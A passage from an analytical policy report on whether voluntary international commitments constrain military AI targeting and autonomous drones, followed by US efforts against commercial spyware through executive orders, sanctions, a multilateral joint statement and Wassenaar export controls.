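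Ukraine's conduct is also hard to interpret. Its drone crews still mostly choose the targets, as a supporter of the Declaration might hope, but this may be because the software is not yet good enough to replace them. Jamming gives Ukraine a strong reason to adopt more autonomy once the software improves, and the Declaration would not forbid this.

### Target recommendations in Gaza

The best-known Israeli systems in Gaza recommend targets to human users and do not fire weapons. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings as targets, and Lavender recommends people. Israel has not endorsed the Declaration.

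The Israeli military acknowledges that Lavender exists but calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers made more serious allegations: a list of up to 37,000 suspected militants, an error rate of about 10%, and officers who spent around 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack. The military called the figures "baseless in fact" and said the systems help analysts but do not replace them, according to The Cove.

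Scholars disagree about the reported 20 seconds. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) say the early reports probably understated how much time officers had. They attribute the results to how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept. A standard that required training officers to question a machine would help if they were approving its suggestions without thought, but it would do little if their commanders had knowingly set a low threshold for attacking.

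### American operations in Venezuela and Iran

The United States is a better test because it wrote the Declaration. In 2026 it used AI in two large operations. One, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, was in Venezuela, where American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January. Public accounts give few details about what the software did there.

More is known about Operation Epic Fury, the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. The American command for the Middle East reportedly used Maven extensively, and Kahn and colleagues write that it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003.

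According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams work at once and planners may have prepared much of the target list before the war.

American officials insist that people made the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, wrote on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". CNN reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators AI was "not making lethal decisions". No public evidence contradicts them. The documented uses of AI in Iran are recommending targets and planning strikes, and there is no documented case there of a weapon choosing its own target.

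But early in the war, a person's final approval did not prevent a terrible mistake. American forces hit a girls' school that was labelled as a military site in their data, which NOTUS reported was out of date. Public accounts have not established whether software recommended the school, and an old database could have misled human analysts in the same way. In September, witnesses warned Congress that approval may not amount to control if AI leaves people too little time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

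A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive does not require this. If the official was describing current practice, that practice is stricter than the directive, and commanders could relax it without changing the policy.

The United States may have tested and used Maven in Iran in line with the Declaration, but the Declaration has no provision that would let another country verify this.

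### The American expansion

The Pentagon was expanding its drone forces while American diplomats negotiated the Declaration. On 28 August 2023, less than three months before the Declaration's formal launch, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months. She wanted them to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

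"Autonomous" was a loose term here, since many of these machines could navigate alone but relied on a person to choose the target. The Switchblade 600, one of the first drones the Pentagon selected, shows its operator a video feed and attacks what the operator marks.

By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had reportedly received hundreds of systems, not thousands. The reported causes were slow production, high prices, unreliable equipment and trouble getting different companies' drones to work together. Norms seem to have played no part in this delay, the most visible in an American autonomy programme in recent years.

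The Pentagon then replaced Replicator with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which started late in 2025 with a budget of $225 million. For the 2027 fiscal year the administration requested about $54 billion for the group, roughly 240 times as much, according to CSIS. Congress may not grant the full amount, and a large part would presumably buy drones that a person directs. Even so, a request of that size is hard to reconcile with the idea that voluntary standards limit the number of autonomous weapons.

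Hegseth has also reorganised the Pentagon around these weapons. In July 2026 he put the military's unmanned systems under a single manager (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would buy drones and learn from their use in combat. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) says it would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has over equipment and careers. Each service will also create its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker 2026).

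The command does not exist yet. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing it, and the Pentagon needs legislation to establish it fully. In a memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, the team's leaders promised to name a commander to the president by 7 January 2027. They added that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has. The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Directive 3000.09 will still apply to whatever the command buys, but the command's leaders will be under pressure to deliver quickly, and weapons reviewers will have many more systems to assess.

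Changes to targeting may matter sooner. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a permanent programme with stable funding. Every American regional command was already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In April, the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how the services choose and attack targets together. It has not published the text, but Bloomberg saw it. A person starts each step under the older procedures, but under the new doctrine AI is expected to start some steps while a person supervises, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which recounts Bloomberg's report.

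A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders control each engagement. This is compatible with the new doctrine, because a person would still approve the attack, but could do so later in the process, after software has found the target, checked it and matched it with a weapon.

### Armed drones and anti-satellite missiles

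The United States had tried voluntary standards for military technology before. Its 2016 declaration on exports of armed drones achieved little. Its 2022 pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests looks more successful, although the evidence that it worked is weaker than it first appears.

More than 40 governments joined the drone declaration in October 2016, and the total later reached 53. They agreed that international law applies to armed drones, that exporters should consider a buyer's record on human rights and the law of war, and that governments should be open about their sales. They also planned to write more detailed standards and held talks on them, but do not appear to have published an agreed set.

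China, Israel and Russia did not join the declaration. China kept selling armed drones to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and American companies complained that they were losing business. The United States then loosened its own rules, letting companies sell armed drones directly to foreign governments in 2018 and applying an international missile-control arrangement less strictly to slower drones in 2020. The declaration banned no sales, so neither change violated it.

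In April 2022 Vice President Harris promised that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles that fly directly from Earth to their target. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same pledge. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the same pledge.

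No country is publicly known to have destroyed a satellite in a test since Russia did in November 2021. This is encouraging, but destructive intercepts were already rare. There were four in the fifteen years before the pledge, by China in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. Eleven years passed between the American and Indian intercepts without any pledge, so the quiet period since 2021 could easily be chance.

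The states that made the pledge also gave up little. The United States is the only one of them that has ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, and it had last done so fourteen years before the pledge. It remained free to develop other anti-satellite weapons. In September 2026 the Air Force secretary revealed that the United States has weapons in orbit.

| | Armed drone exports (2016) | Anti-satellite tests (2022) | Military AI (2023) |
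|---|---|---|---|
| Participating states | 53 | 37 by the end of 2023 | 58 by November 2024 |
| Promise | Export and use drones responsibly | Conduct no destructive missile tests | Follow ten measures for building and using AI |
| Could outsiders see a breach? | They often learn of sales, but "responsibly" is vague | Yes, from the debris | Rarely |
| Follow-up | Talks on detailed standards | General Assembly resolution | One plenary and three working groups, then American suspension |
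| Later conduct | Chinese sales continued; American rules loosened | No known destructive tests | New policies in some states; large American expansion |

The pledge on missile tests still has advantages over the others. It rules out one specific act, and radars in several countries can detect the debris, so a government could hardly break it in secret. A test also endangers the satellites and astronauts of the country that conducts it, so most governments lose little by giving tests up. Drone exports, by contrast, bring in money and influence, and a seller that holds back may lose the contract to a competitor.

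Autonomous weapons resemble drone exports more than anti-satellite tests. A military that gives up autonomous weapons may lose an advantage to one that doesn't, and mistakes with them mostly harm other people. Governments could make a pledge as precise as the anti-satellite one, for instance by promising never to use weapons that select people as targets, but violations would not be as visible because radar can't track a software setting.

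### Experiments with officers and the public

Standards might also work by changing how individual officers behave. Under the Declaration, states should train people to resist automation bias. Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers show less of this bias than civilians.

In May 2025 researchers gave an online exercise to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Dropping a correct answer because of the algorithm's bad advice counted as automation bias, and rejecting its good advice counted as algorithm aversion. The researchers compared the cadets' results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

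The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians and better at judging when to trust the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and practice with AI probably help, but say they cannot prove it. The groups differed in many other ways. All the cadets attended one American academy, volunteered for the study and earned a small amount of course credit, while the civilians came from several countries. The cadets also faced no enemy and saw no civilians dying, so an officer in a war might do worse.

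Trusting an automated system too little can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under stress, rejected its output. Training officers only to distrust machines would not have saved the passengers. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people made more automation errors when a system was consistently very accurate, because they stopped checking it. As targeting software improves, officers may get worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

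The experiment measured the possible benefits of training, and West Point's training is shaped more by the Army than by any international declaration. To test the Declaration itself, researchers could tell a random half of the officers that their government had endorsed it, then give everyone the same targeting task and compare the errors. A similar experiment could test whether the public is less willing to support an attack that violates a commitment. No such experiment on the Declaration appears to have been published, so there is no good estimate of how much it influences people.

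### Better testing and accountability

Supporters of voluntary standards can accept most of this and still defend the standards. They might say that the Declaration asked militaries to test autonomous weapons properly and hold people responsible for them, but never promised fewer of these weapons.

The Australian policy supports this argument, since its named officials and documented handovers would make it easier to find out who accepted a risk. But there is still little agreement on the details. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked governments to begin developing common good practices on testing, legal reviews, auditing and reviews after military action. The Declaration's suspended working groups might have developed some of these practices.

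An American plan to protect civilians provides better evidence, because auditors have examined it. It is a domestic plan that covers all military operations, not just those that use AI. The Pentagon adopted the plan in August 2022, with 133 actions to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found that by February 2025 the department had mostly achieved seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly achieved the other four. The department had hired specialists, set up a centre for civilian protection, and nearly finished a system for tracking cases of harm.

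In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary proposed major changes to the plan. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the department had already ended funding for the tracking system, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. One regional command had given up most of its civilian-harm work by March 2025. The plan also had problems before the change of administration. Fifteen parts of the department struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not decide who was responsible for each action until December 2024.

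The plan shows that a military can turn a general promise into staff, procedures and data in about two and a half years, and that new leaders can quickly dismantle them, even though federal law requires the department to have a civilian-harm policy and a protection centre. The inspector general warned that the department might no longer comply with that policy and recommended a plan to make sure it met the law. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed one.

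Meanwhile, the written rules continued to improve. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) describes a revised targeting manual that adds requirements for reducing civilian harm. But the people meant to carry out these protections were leaving at the same time, so published doctrine alone doesn't show that American protections became stronger.

Outsiders know about this gap because the inspector general could demand documents, interview officials and publish the results. No one has similar powers to check whether states follow the Declaration. An endorsing state could issue a good policy, cut the staff who apply it, and still look compliant.

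Some members of Congress want more of this kind of scrutiny. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to give Congress reports of incidents involving autonomous weapons and details of its AI safety testing, according to NOTUS. The public might never see the incident reports. The House version would extend Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main autonomy policy, to software that plans attacks and recommends targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would cover systems like Maven. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, called the extension a "big change".

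## How did the United States build a coalition against commercial spyware?

The United States began by penalising spyware companies. In March 2023 it limited which commercial spyware its own agencies could use, and three days later it announced a joint statement with ten other governments. By September 2024 the group had grown to 21 governments. Like the Political Declaration on military AI, the joint statement is a political commitment that nobody can enforce. But American officials backed it with export restrictions, visa bans and financial sanctions, which they never did for the Declaration.

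### Pegasus in a Salvadoran newsroom

In January 2022, Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto and the campaign group Access Now reported that someone had used Pegasus spyware to hack 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador between July 2020 and November 2021. Twenty-two of the victims worked at El Faro, a news site that had reported on secret talks between President Nayib Bukele's government and the MS-13 gang. Whoever ran the spyware could have identified the journalists' sources.

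NSO Group says it sells Pegasus only to police and intelligence agencies. Citizen Lab linked one attempt to hack the news outlet El Faro to a Pegasus customer that operated almost entirely inside El Salvador. The Salvadoran government denied being a customer, and the investigators had no contract or confession to prove that it was. Still, it is hard to think of another government that would have cared so much about Salvadoran newsrooms.

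American officials were targets too. CircleID's *Biden Administration Bans Federal Agencies from Using Commercial Spyware* (2023) mentions several employees of the US embassy in Uganda. According to the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Executive Order on Commercial Spyware* (2023), the government had by then found 50 American personnel, in at least ten countries, whose devices were confirmed or suspected targets. Public reports had identified fewer than a dozen. The targeting gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies their own reason to support restrictions. A government that buys spyware to watch its critics can also use it to learn which of them talk to American diplomats.

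### From a software flaw to a government customer

A researcher finds a flaw in a phone's software and sells an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, to a broker or a spyware company. The company combines exploits with software that copies data, and adds a control panel that a police officer can use without hacking skills. It sells the package to a government, sometimes through a reseller, and the government chooses the targets. When Apple or Google fixes the flaw, the company needs a new exploit, so spyware is expensive to maintain.

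Each stage gives governments somewhere to apply pressure.

| Who | Example | Possible pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit sellers | Positive Technologies (Russia) | Export controls, Entity List |
| Skilled staff | Former US intelligence officers hired by DarkMatter, an Emirati company | Limits on working for foreign companies |
| Developers | NSO Group and Candiru (Israel), Cytrox (North Macedonia) | Entity List, sanctions, visa bans |
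| Resellers and holding companies | Intellexa Limited and Thalestris (Ireland) | Sanctions |
| Investors | Private investment funds | Warnings, risk of sanctions |
| Government customers | Police and intelligence agencies | Purchasing rules at home, diplomacy abroad |

The companies behind Predator, a rival to Pegasus that was sold under the Intellexa name, show why one country would struggle to curb commercial spyware alone. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024) describes their roles. A Hungarian company first developed the spyware, and a North Macedonian one later took over. A Greek company exported surveillance tools to authoritarian governments. One Irish company resold technology and held assets, and another held the distribution rights and managed the money. If Greece alone had shut down the company there,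 the others could have carried on.

### The 2021 listings

On 4 November 2021 the Commerce Department put two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, on the Entity List, which cut them off from most American technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021), foreign governments had used their products against officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. The department also listed two companies that trafficked in exploits, Positive Technologies in Russia and Computer Security Initiative Consultancy in Singapore.

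The legal standard is fairly low. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted or might act against American security or foreign policy interests. They don't have to prove a crime in court or consult the public first, so they can act quickly. NSO said it was "dismayed" and argued that its products help the United States by preventing terrorism and crime, according to OCCRP's *U.S. Blacklists Pegasus Spyware Producer*. It also appealed.

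The listings were a striking step to take against companies from a close ally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), described them as part of an effort to put human rights "at the center of U.S. foreign policy". But American agencies could still have bought Pegasus. The FBI had bought a licence to test it, though it said it had never used Pegasus in an investigation.

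### What Executive Order 14093 forbids

President Biden closed most of that gap on 27 March 2023. The White House's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) forbids federal agencies to make "operational use" of commercial spyware if they determine, from credible information, that it poses a significant counterintelligence or security risk to the US government or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or person. Operational use means hacking into a device remotely, without its owner's or user's consent, to take its contents, record sound or video, or track its location.

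The order lists seven circumstances that can indicate these risks.

| Risk | Spyware may pose it when |
|---|---|
| Security | A foreign government or person has used or acquired it to hack, or try to hack, the computers of the US government or its personnel |
| Security | The supplier keeps, transfers or uses the data it collects without permission from the licensed user or the US government |
| Security | The supplier has disclosed, or intends to disclose, non-public information about the US government or its activities without permission |
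| Security | A foreign government or person that conducts intelligence activities against the United States controls the supplier |
| Improper use | A foreign government or person has used it, or another of the vendor's spyware products, to collect information on people such as journalists, activists or politicians in order to intimidate them, curb dissent or enable other abuses |
| Improper use | A foreign government or person has used it, or another of the vendor's spyware products, to monitor an American without consent, so as to track or target that person without proper legal authority, safeguards and oversight |
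| Improper use | The supplier sells spyware to governments that, according to credible reports in the State Department's annual human rights reports, engage in systematic political repression |

The last test is the broadest, because it can apply before anyone has misused the spyware. Spyware sold to a government that tortures prisoners can fail the test even if nobody has caught that government hacking a journalist. However, the test depends on the State Department's reports, so spyware can pass more easily if the department documents less repression.

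Meeting one of the tests doesn't automatically disqualify a product. The agency must also consider whether the supplier knew, or should have known, about the risk and whether the supplier did enough to remove it, for example by cancelling a contract. This gives companies a reason to drop abusive customers. But a company could also sell to a repressive government, cancel the contract when a newspaper finds out, and still hope to sell to US agencies.

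The order still lets agencies hack phones with commercial spyware that passes its tests. They can also buy any product for testing, research, cybersecurity or developing defences, and can use spyware in criminal investigations into its illegal sale or use. In "extraordinary circumstances", if there is no feasible alternative, a senior official can waive the prohibition for up to a year, but must tell the president within 72 hours.

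Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023), a law firm's analysis, points out that the order doesn't cover spyware the government makes itself, or mention purchases by state and local police. The order's definitions cover only complete software packages, so an agency could apparently buy a single exploit and build its own tool around it. They also cover only remote access, which excludes the equipment police use to unlock a phone they have already seized.

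### How officials would judge a purchase

If the FBI wants to hack a drug trafficker's phone with a foreign company's product, it must still satisfy the ordinary law on searches, usually by getting a warrant. Before buying, it must also read a classified assessment of the spyware industry, which the Director of National Intelligence updates twice a year, and ask for any further information on the product. It must then apply the tests and consider whether the company has reasonable procedures for spotting and stopping abuse by its customers.

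The attorney general or the deputy attorney general must certify that the product poses no significant risk of either kind. Other agencies need a certificate from the secretary of defense or homeland security, the director of national intelligence, or the head of the CIA or the National Security Agency. The FBI then explains its decision to the president's national security adviser and waits seven days, unless the adviser clears it sooner. The order doesn't expressly let the adviser veto the decision, but the wait would give the White House time to intervene if it objected.

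Suppose that, a year later, Citizen Lab finds that another customer used the same company's spyware on a reporter. The FBI has to repeat its analysis. If it now sees a significant risk, it must stop using the product as soon as it reasonably can without compromising ongoing operations. If the company has already cancelled that customer's contract and helped investigators, the FBI might conclude that it can continue.

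The public would probably learn none of this. When a reporter asked in 2023 whether there would be a list of banned products, an official said the order deliberately didn't create one, so that agencies would judge each case separately. Secrecy protects intelligence about the vendors, and a published list could soon have been out of date. But outsiders can't tell whether agencies apply the tests consistently, and foreign governments that want to copy American decisions don't know what they are.

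In one purchase that became public, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract on 27 September 2024 with the American branch of Paragon, an Israeli company whose Graphite spyware can enter a phone without the owner clicking anything. The White House began a review, and the contract was on hold by 8 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon*. The order therefore delayed at least one contract, although the Trump administration lifted the hold in August 2025. A July 2026 letter on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) contains a request to ICE for its notifications and analyses under the order, so even Congress apparently had trouble finding out how the agency had applied the tests.

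By the time the hold ended, an American investment firm had bought Paragon. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, called the arrangement an "end run around the executive order", which he said had always been insufficient but was "the best protection we had". American ownership could help Paragon pass the order's test on foreign control, but not the other six tests. Officials had included domestic suppliers in the 2023 order so that companies could not escape it by moving to the United States.

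### Visa bans and financial sanctions

The order made the American government more careful about buying spyware, but it did not directly restrict the people who sold it to others. On 5 February 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that the United States would restrict visas for people involved in misusing spyware, including those who helped or profited. The policy extends to their spouses and children, according to TechTarget, and to people who normally don't need a visa, according to *Biden administration is rolling out policy to restrict visas* (Madhani and Bajak, 2024). That includes Israelis, who had been able to visit the United States without a visa since late 2023.

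The State Department first used its visa restriction policy in April 2024, against 13 people. *Promoting Accountability for the Misuse of Commercial Spyware* (U.S. Department of State, 2024) announced a second set of restrictions that September, on people who had developed or sold spyware. The department named nobody either time because American law makes visa records confidential.

Ron Deibert, the director of Citizen Lab, welcomed the policy because spyware companies can change their names to avoid sanctions, but their executives can't easily do the same. He wished the government could also "name and shame" the people it barred. Just Security similarly argues that the effect of such measures depends on the public knowing whom they target. An investor doing a background check wouldn't find a secret ban. Secret bans can still deter people inside the industry, who will hear when a colleague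 can't visit a customer in New York or a child at an American university.

On 5 March 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, a corporate specialist named Sara Hamou, and five companies. It accused them of helping to develop, operate or distribute spyware that foreign actors had used against American officials, journalists and policy experts. Four of the companies had been on the Entity List since July 2023.

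The sanctions also covered any company at least half owned by sanctioned people or companies. Dilian couldn't avoid them by starting a new company in his own name, though he might have used a friend's. In September 2024 the Treasury added five people and one offshore company, according to *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions* by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. This brought the total to seven people and six companies. ICIJ lists Egypt's intelligence services and a Sudanese paramilitary group among Intellexa's customers. The Treasury sanctioned neither of them in these two rounds, which targeted only suppliers.

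### What the joint statement commits states to do

American penalties work best if other countries don't offer the companies a refuge. The White House's *Joint Statement on Efforts To Counter the Proliferation and Misuse* (2023), issued on 30 March 2023, contains five commitments:

- set up safeguards so that the government's own use of commercial spyware respects human rights and the rule of law;
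- prevent exports of software, technology and equipment to users who are likely to hack people maliciously;
- share information about how spyware spreads and who misuses it;
- work with companies and civil society on standards and public awareness; and
- persuade more governments to join, align their export rules, and push the industry and its investors to reform.

The export commitment is the most specific, but each state carries it out under its own laws and policies. The statement has no deadlines, reporting requirements or inspectors. Sharing information may be the most useful commitment, because one government might know who owns a spyware company while another knows who its customers hacked.

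Other governments that join the statement commit to much less than Biden's order requires of American agencies. They don't have to reject a company that sells to repressive governments, or have a minister certify each purchase. Germany's federal police bought a version of Pegasus before Germany joined, and the statement would allow another such purchase if Germany had safeguards for using the spyware.

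The group grew in two steps, both in 2024.

| Date | States that joined | Total |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, Denmark, France, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States | 11 |
| March 2024 | Finland, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Poland, South Korea | 17 |
| September 2024 | Austria, Estonia, Lithuania, Netherlands | 21 |

Latvia's government approved joining that November, according to The Baltic Times' *Latvia and other countries to tackle proliferation and misuse of commercial spyware* (2024). Dorothy Shea, an American ambassador at the UN, later counted 11 original members and 11 more, according to VOA's *Confronting the Threat of Commercial Spyware*. That total of 22 appears to be the latest official count. *Civil society open letter in response to recent spyware abuse cases*, from the European press freedom group ECPMF, gives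 23. But it counts only ten EU countries, and the September 2024 list already had eleven, so 22 is the safer number.

### Recruiting at the Summit for Democracy

The spyware coalition grew mainly through the Summit for Democracy, a series of international meetings that Biden started in 2021. The summits gave governments a deadline for signing and some good publicity for doing so. The United States invited 121 foreign partners to the second summit, in March 2023, and signed its own order on spyware two days before it opened. American officials could then tell other governments that the United States had already accepted stricter limits. They were also under pressure at home, where a bipartisan group of lawmakers urged Blinken that month to form an "international coalition" against spyware, according to KION's *White House says 50 US officials targeted with spyware*, a CNN report.

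The United States chose which governments to ask to sign the statement instead of inviting every summit guest. In a briefing during the third summit, in Seoul in March 2024, a White House official said the administration didn't want the statement to "whitewash reputations" of countries that misused spyware or hosted companies that enabled abuse. Officials therefore held private talks before each summit and announced the results there. In Seoul, the United States also hosted a panel with a Salvadoran journalist who had been a spyware target, a Lebanese reporter, an investor and the head of Google's threat analysis team. The member states held their first in-person meeting the next day.

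Poland joined in Seoul despite a serious spyware scandal. Under the Law and Justice party, which lost power in December 2023, Polish agencies had used Pegasus on opposition politicians and others. The new government's deputy foreign minister told the summit that Poland was signing because of this experience. The explanation is believable, but signing was also politically easy because the blame fell on the government's rivals. Madhani and Bajak list Greece, Hungary, Spain, Mexico and Thailand as other countries with recent abuses, and none of them was among the 21 members. In 2024, Greece, Hungary and Spain still had the same prime ministers as when their scandals broke.

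In Ireland, by contrast, the problem was that spyware companies had been using the country to move money, the White House official said. The Treasury had sanctioned two companies based there less than two weeks before Ireland signed. The Government of Ireland's *Ireland joins international efforts to counter the proliferation and misuse* (2024) doesn't mention this and cites the need for "a coordinated international response". The timing suggests that the sanctions helped persuade Ireland to sign, though Irish officials may have decided earlier.

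### Why major producers stayed out

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found in 2024 that companies in the spyware trade were concentrated in Israel, India and Italy, none of which was among the coalition's 21 members. Israel and India sent representatives to the Seoul summit but didn't sign.

None of the three seems to have publicly explained its absence. The American fear of whitewashing partly explains it, since welcoming Israel would have been awkward while NSO was on the Entity List. Israel also had reasons to stay away. Its defence ministry licenses spyware exports, and The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israeli governments had used Pegasus sales to win diplomatic support. Promising to align export policy with other countries would have made that harder. India faced accusations that it had used Pegasus on journalists and opposition politicians, and a reporter at the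 Seoul briefing said it had reacted angrily when Apple warned Indian users about state-sponsored hacking.

The choice of a summit for democracies as the forum excluded China and Russia, though both have companies that help governments hack. The Washington Times (2024) reported on leaked files from I-Soon, a Chinese contractor that appeared to have hacked at least 14 governments. But authoritarian countries weren't the main source of the products that worried the coalition. Rose Jackson of the Atlantic Council, who worked in the Obama administration, recalled surveillance companies that served repressive African governments. She said that "no one cared," and that almost all of the companies were European, American or Israeli.

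The absence of these producers weakens the export commitment most, because a promise by New Zealand or Costa Rica to control spyware exports changes little if the companies are in Tel Aviv or Milan. Their absence matters less for the American penalties, which hurt NSO without Israel's agreement. The coalition also did little at first about people who sell exploits. When a reporter in Seoul asked about American researchers selling exploits abroad, the official pointed to the Pall Mall Process, a separate initiative by Britain and France.

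### The case for a full ban

Many digital rights groups think this approach is too weak. Article 19's *Civil Society Joint Statement on the Use of Surveillance Spyware* (2024) calls for an EU-wide ban on making, selling, buying or using spyware that interferes disproportionately with fundamental rights and that no safeguards could make acceptable. It also calls for a complete ban on private companies developing and selling commercial spyware, and for a moratorium in the EU until new law is in place.

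The best argument for a ban is that spyware is hard to use in moderation. A wiretap records calls, whereas Pegasus can give an investigator years of photographs, messages and movements, including those of people the suspect knows. Victims seldom find out, so few can complain to a court. Polish agencies abused Pegasus even though the country had courts and a parliament. The trade also gives people a reason to keep software flaws secret, which leaves everyone else's phones open to attack. A ban on private sales would be easier to monitor than a promise of responsible use, because any sale would violate the ban.

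Governments that oppose a full ban say the police sometimes need these tools. Ireland has stated that the tools can play a "legitimate and important role" when agencies respect human rights. Criminals use encrypted messages that a wiretap can't read. Mexico's experience supports both sides. The authorities reportedly used Pegasus in the hunt for the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, but Mexico is also one of the best-known places where journalists and activists were hacked.

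A ban on private sales would also affect countries unequally. The United States and China can build their own spyware, but Estonia might have to do without, or ask a larger ally for help. Some governments would probably turn to suppliers in countries that hadn't accepted the ban.

The American approach had the advantage of speed, since officials used existing powers to act against particular companies while other governments were still discussing what to do. Supporters also had some hope that the government could apply pressure as a customer. A commentator interviewed in IT Brew's *Ireland, South Korea, and more join US in coalition* (2024) argued that spyware companies need a "constant influx of cash" and might not survive if large governments stopped buying. That may be true of some companies, but rich authoritarian governments can buy spyware too. The argument also supports a ban better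 than it supports Biden's order, which still lets American agencies buy from any company that passes the tests.

Another advantage of an EU ban over the joint statement is that it would bind Greece, Hungary and Italy, which all host or have hosted spyware companies and which the American coalition left out. A ban would be hard to pass, however, because governments that use spyware would have to vote for it and would probably demand an exception for national security.

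A state can support both a moratorium on spyware and the joint statement. Costa Rica became the first country to back a moratorium in April 2022, and a year later it was one of the eleven countries that signed the statement.

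## How do export rules and shared principles cover other surveillance technology?

Spyware attacks one phone at a time, but governments can watch far more people with equipment that copies internet traffic or cameras that recognise faces. American export law covers hacking tools and some network equipment, while for cameras the United States has mostly targeted particular Chinese companies. Only voluntary principles deal with how governments use these tools on their own residents, and in early 2026 the United States left the coalition that published them.

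### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of states that keep common lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members promise to require an export licence for everything on the lists. They revise the lists each December, and every member must agree to a change. The lists have no legal force of their own, so each government writes them into its own law. Each government also decides for itself whether to grant a licence, so two members can give opposite answers to the same application.

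The Wassenaar Arrangement had 41 members in 2013, including the United States, Russia and nearly all of the European Union. China and Israel were not members, though Israeli law automatically adopts the group's export control lists (Hinck, 2018). In *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Hinck traces the surveillance entries to the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, which revealed that Western companies had sold monitoring tools to repressive governments. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members to add two kinds of product to the lists.

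One entry covered equipment for monitoring a whole internet network. The other concerned "intrusion software", which evades a device's defences and either takes data from it or makes its programs follow outside instructions. The members controlled the technology for developing intrusion software and the systems that create, deliver, operate or communicate with it, such as the control panel a spyware company sells to the police, but not the software itself. Because of this exclusion, a traveller who took an infected phone abroad was probably not breaking export rules.

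### Why security researchers objected

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply the new entries in May 2015. The proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. By default, officials would have refused licences for tools with "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws the manufacturer hasn't fixed, or "rootkits", which give an intruder deep control of a machine. They could also have demanded a product's source code.

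People who defend computers use many of the same techniques as people who attack them. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's software and writes a short program that proves it by breaking in. Under the draft rule, the researcher might have needed a licence to send that program to the German company, or even to show it to a foreign colleague in the same office, because American law treats that as an export too. Getting a licence could take months, Harley Geiger of the security company Rapid7 told the Associated Press (Abdollah, 2016, *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools*), and criminals could use the flaw in the meantime.

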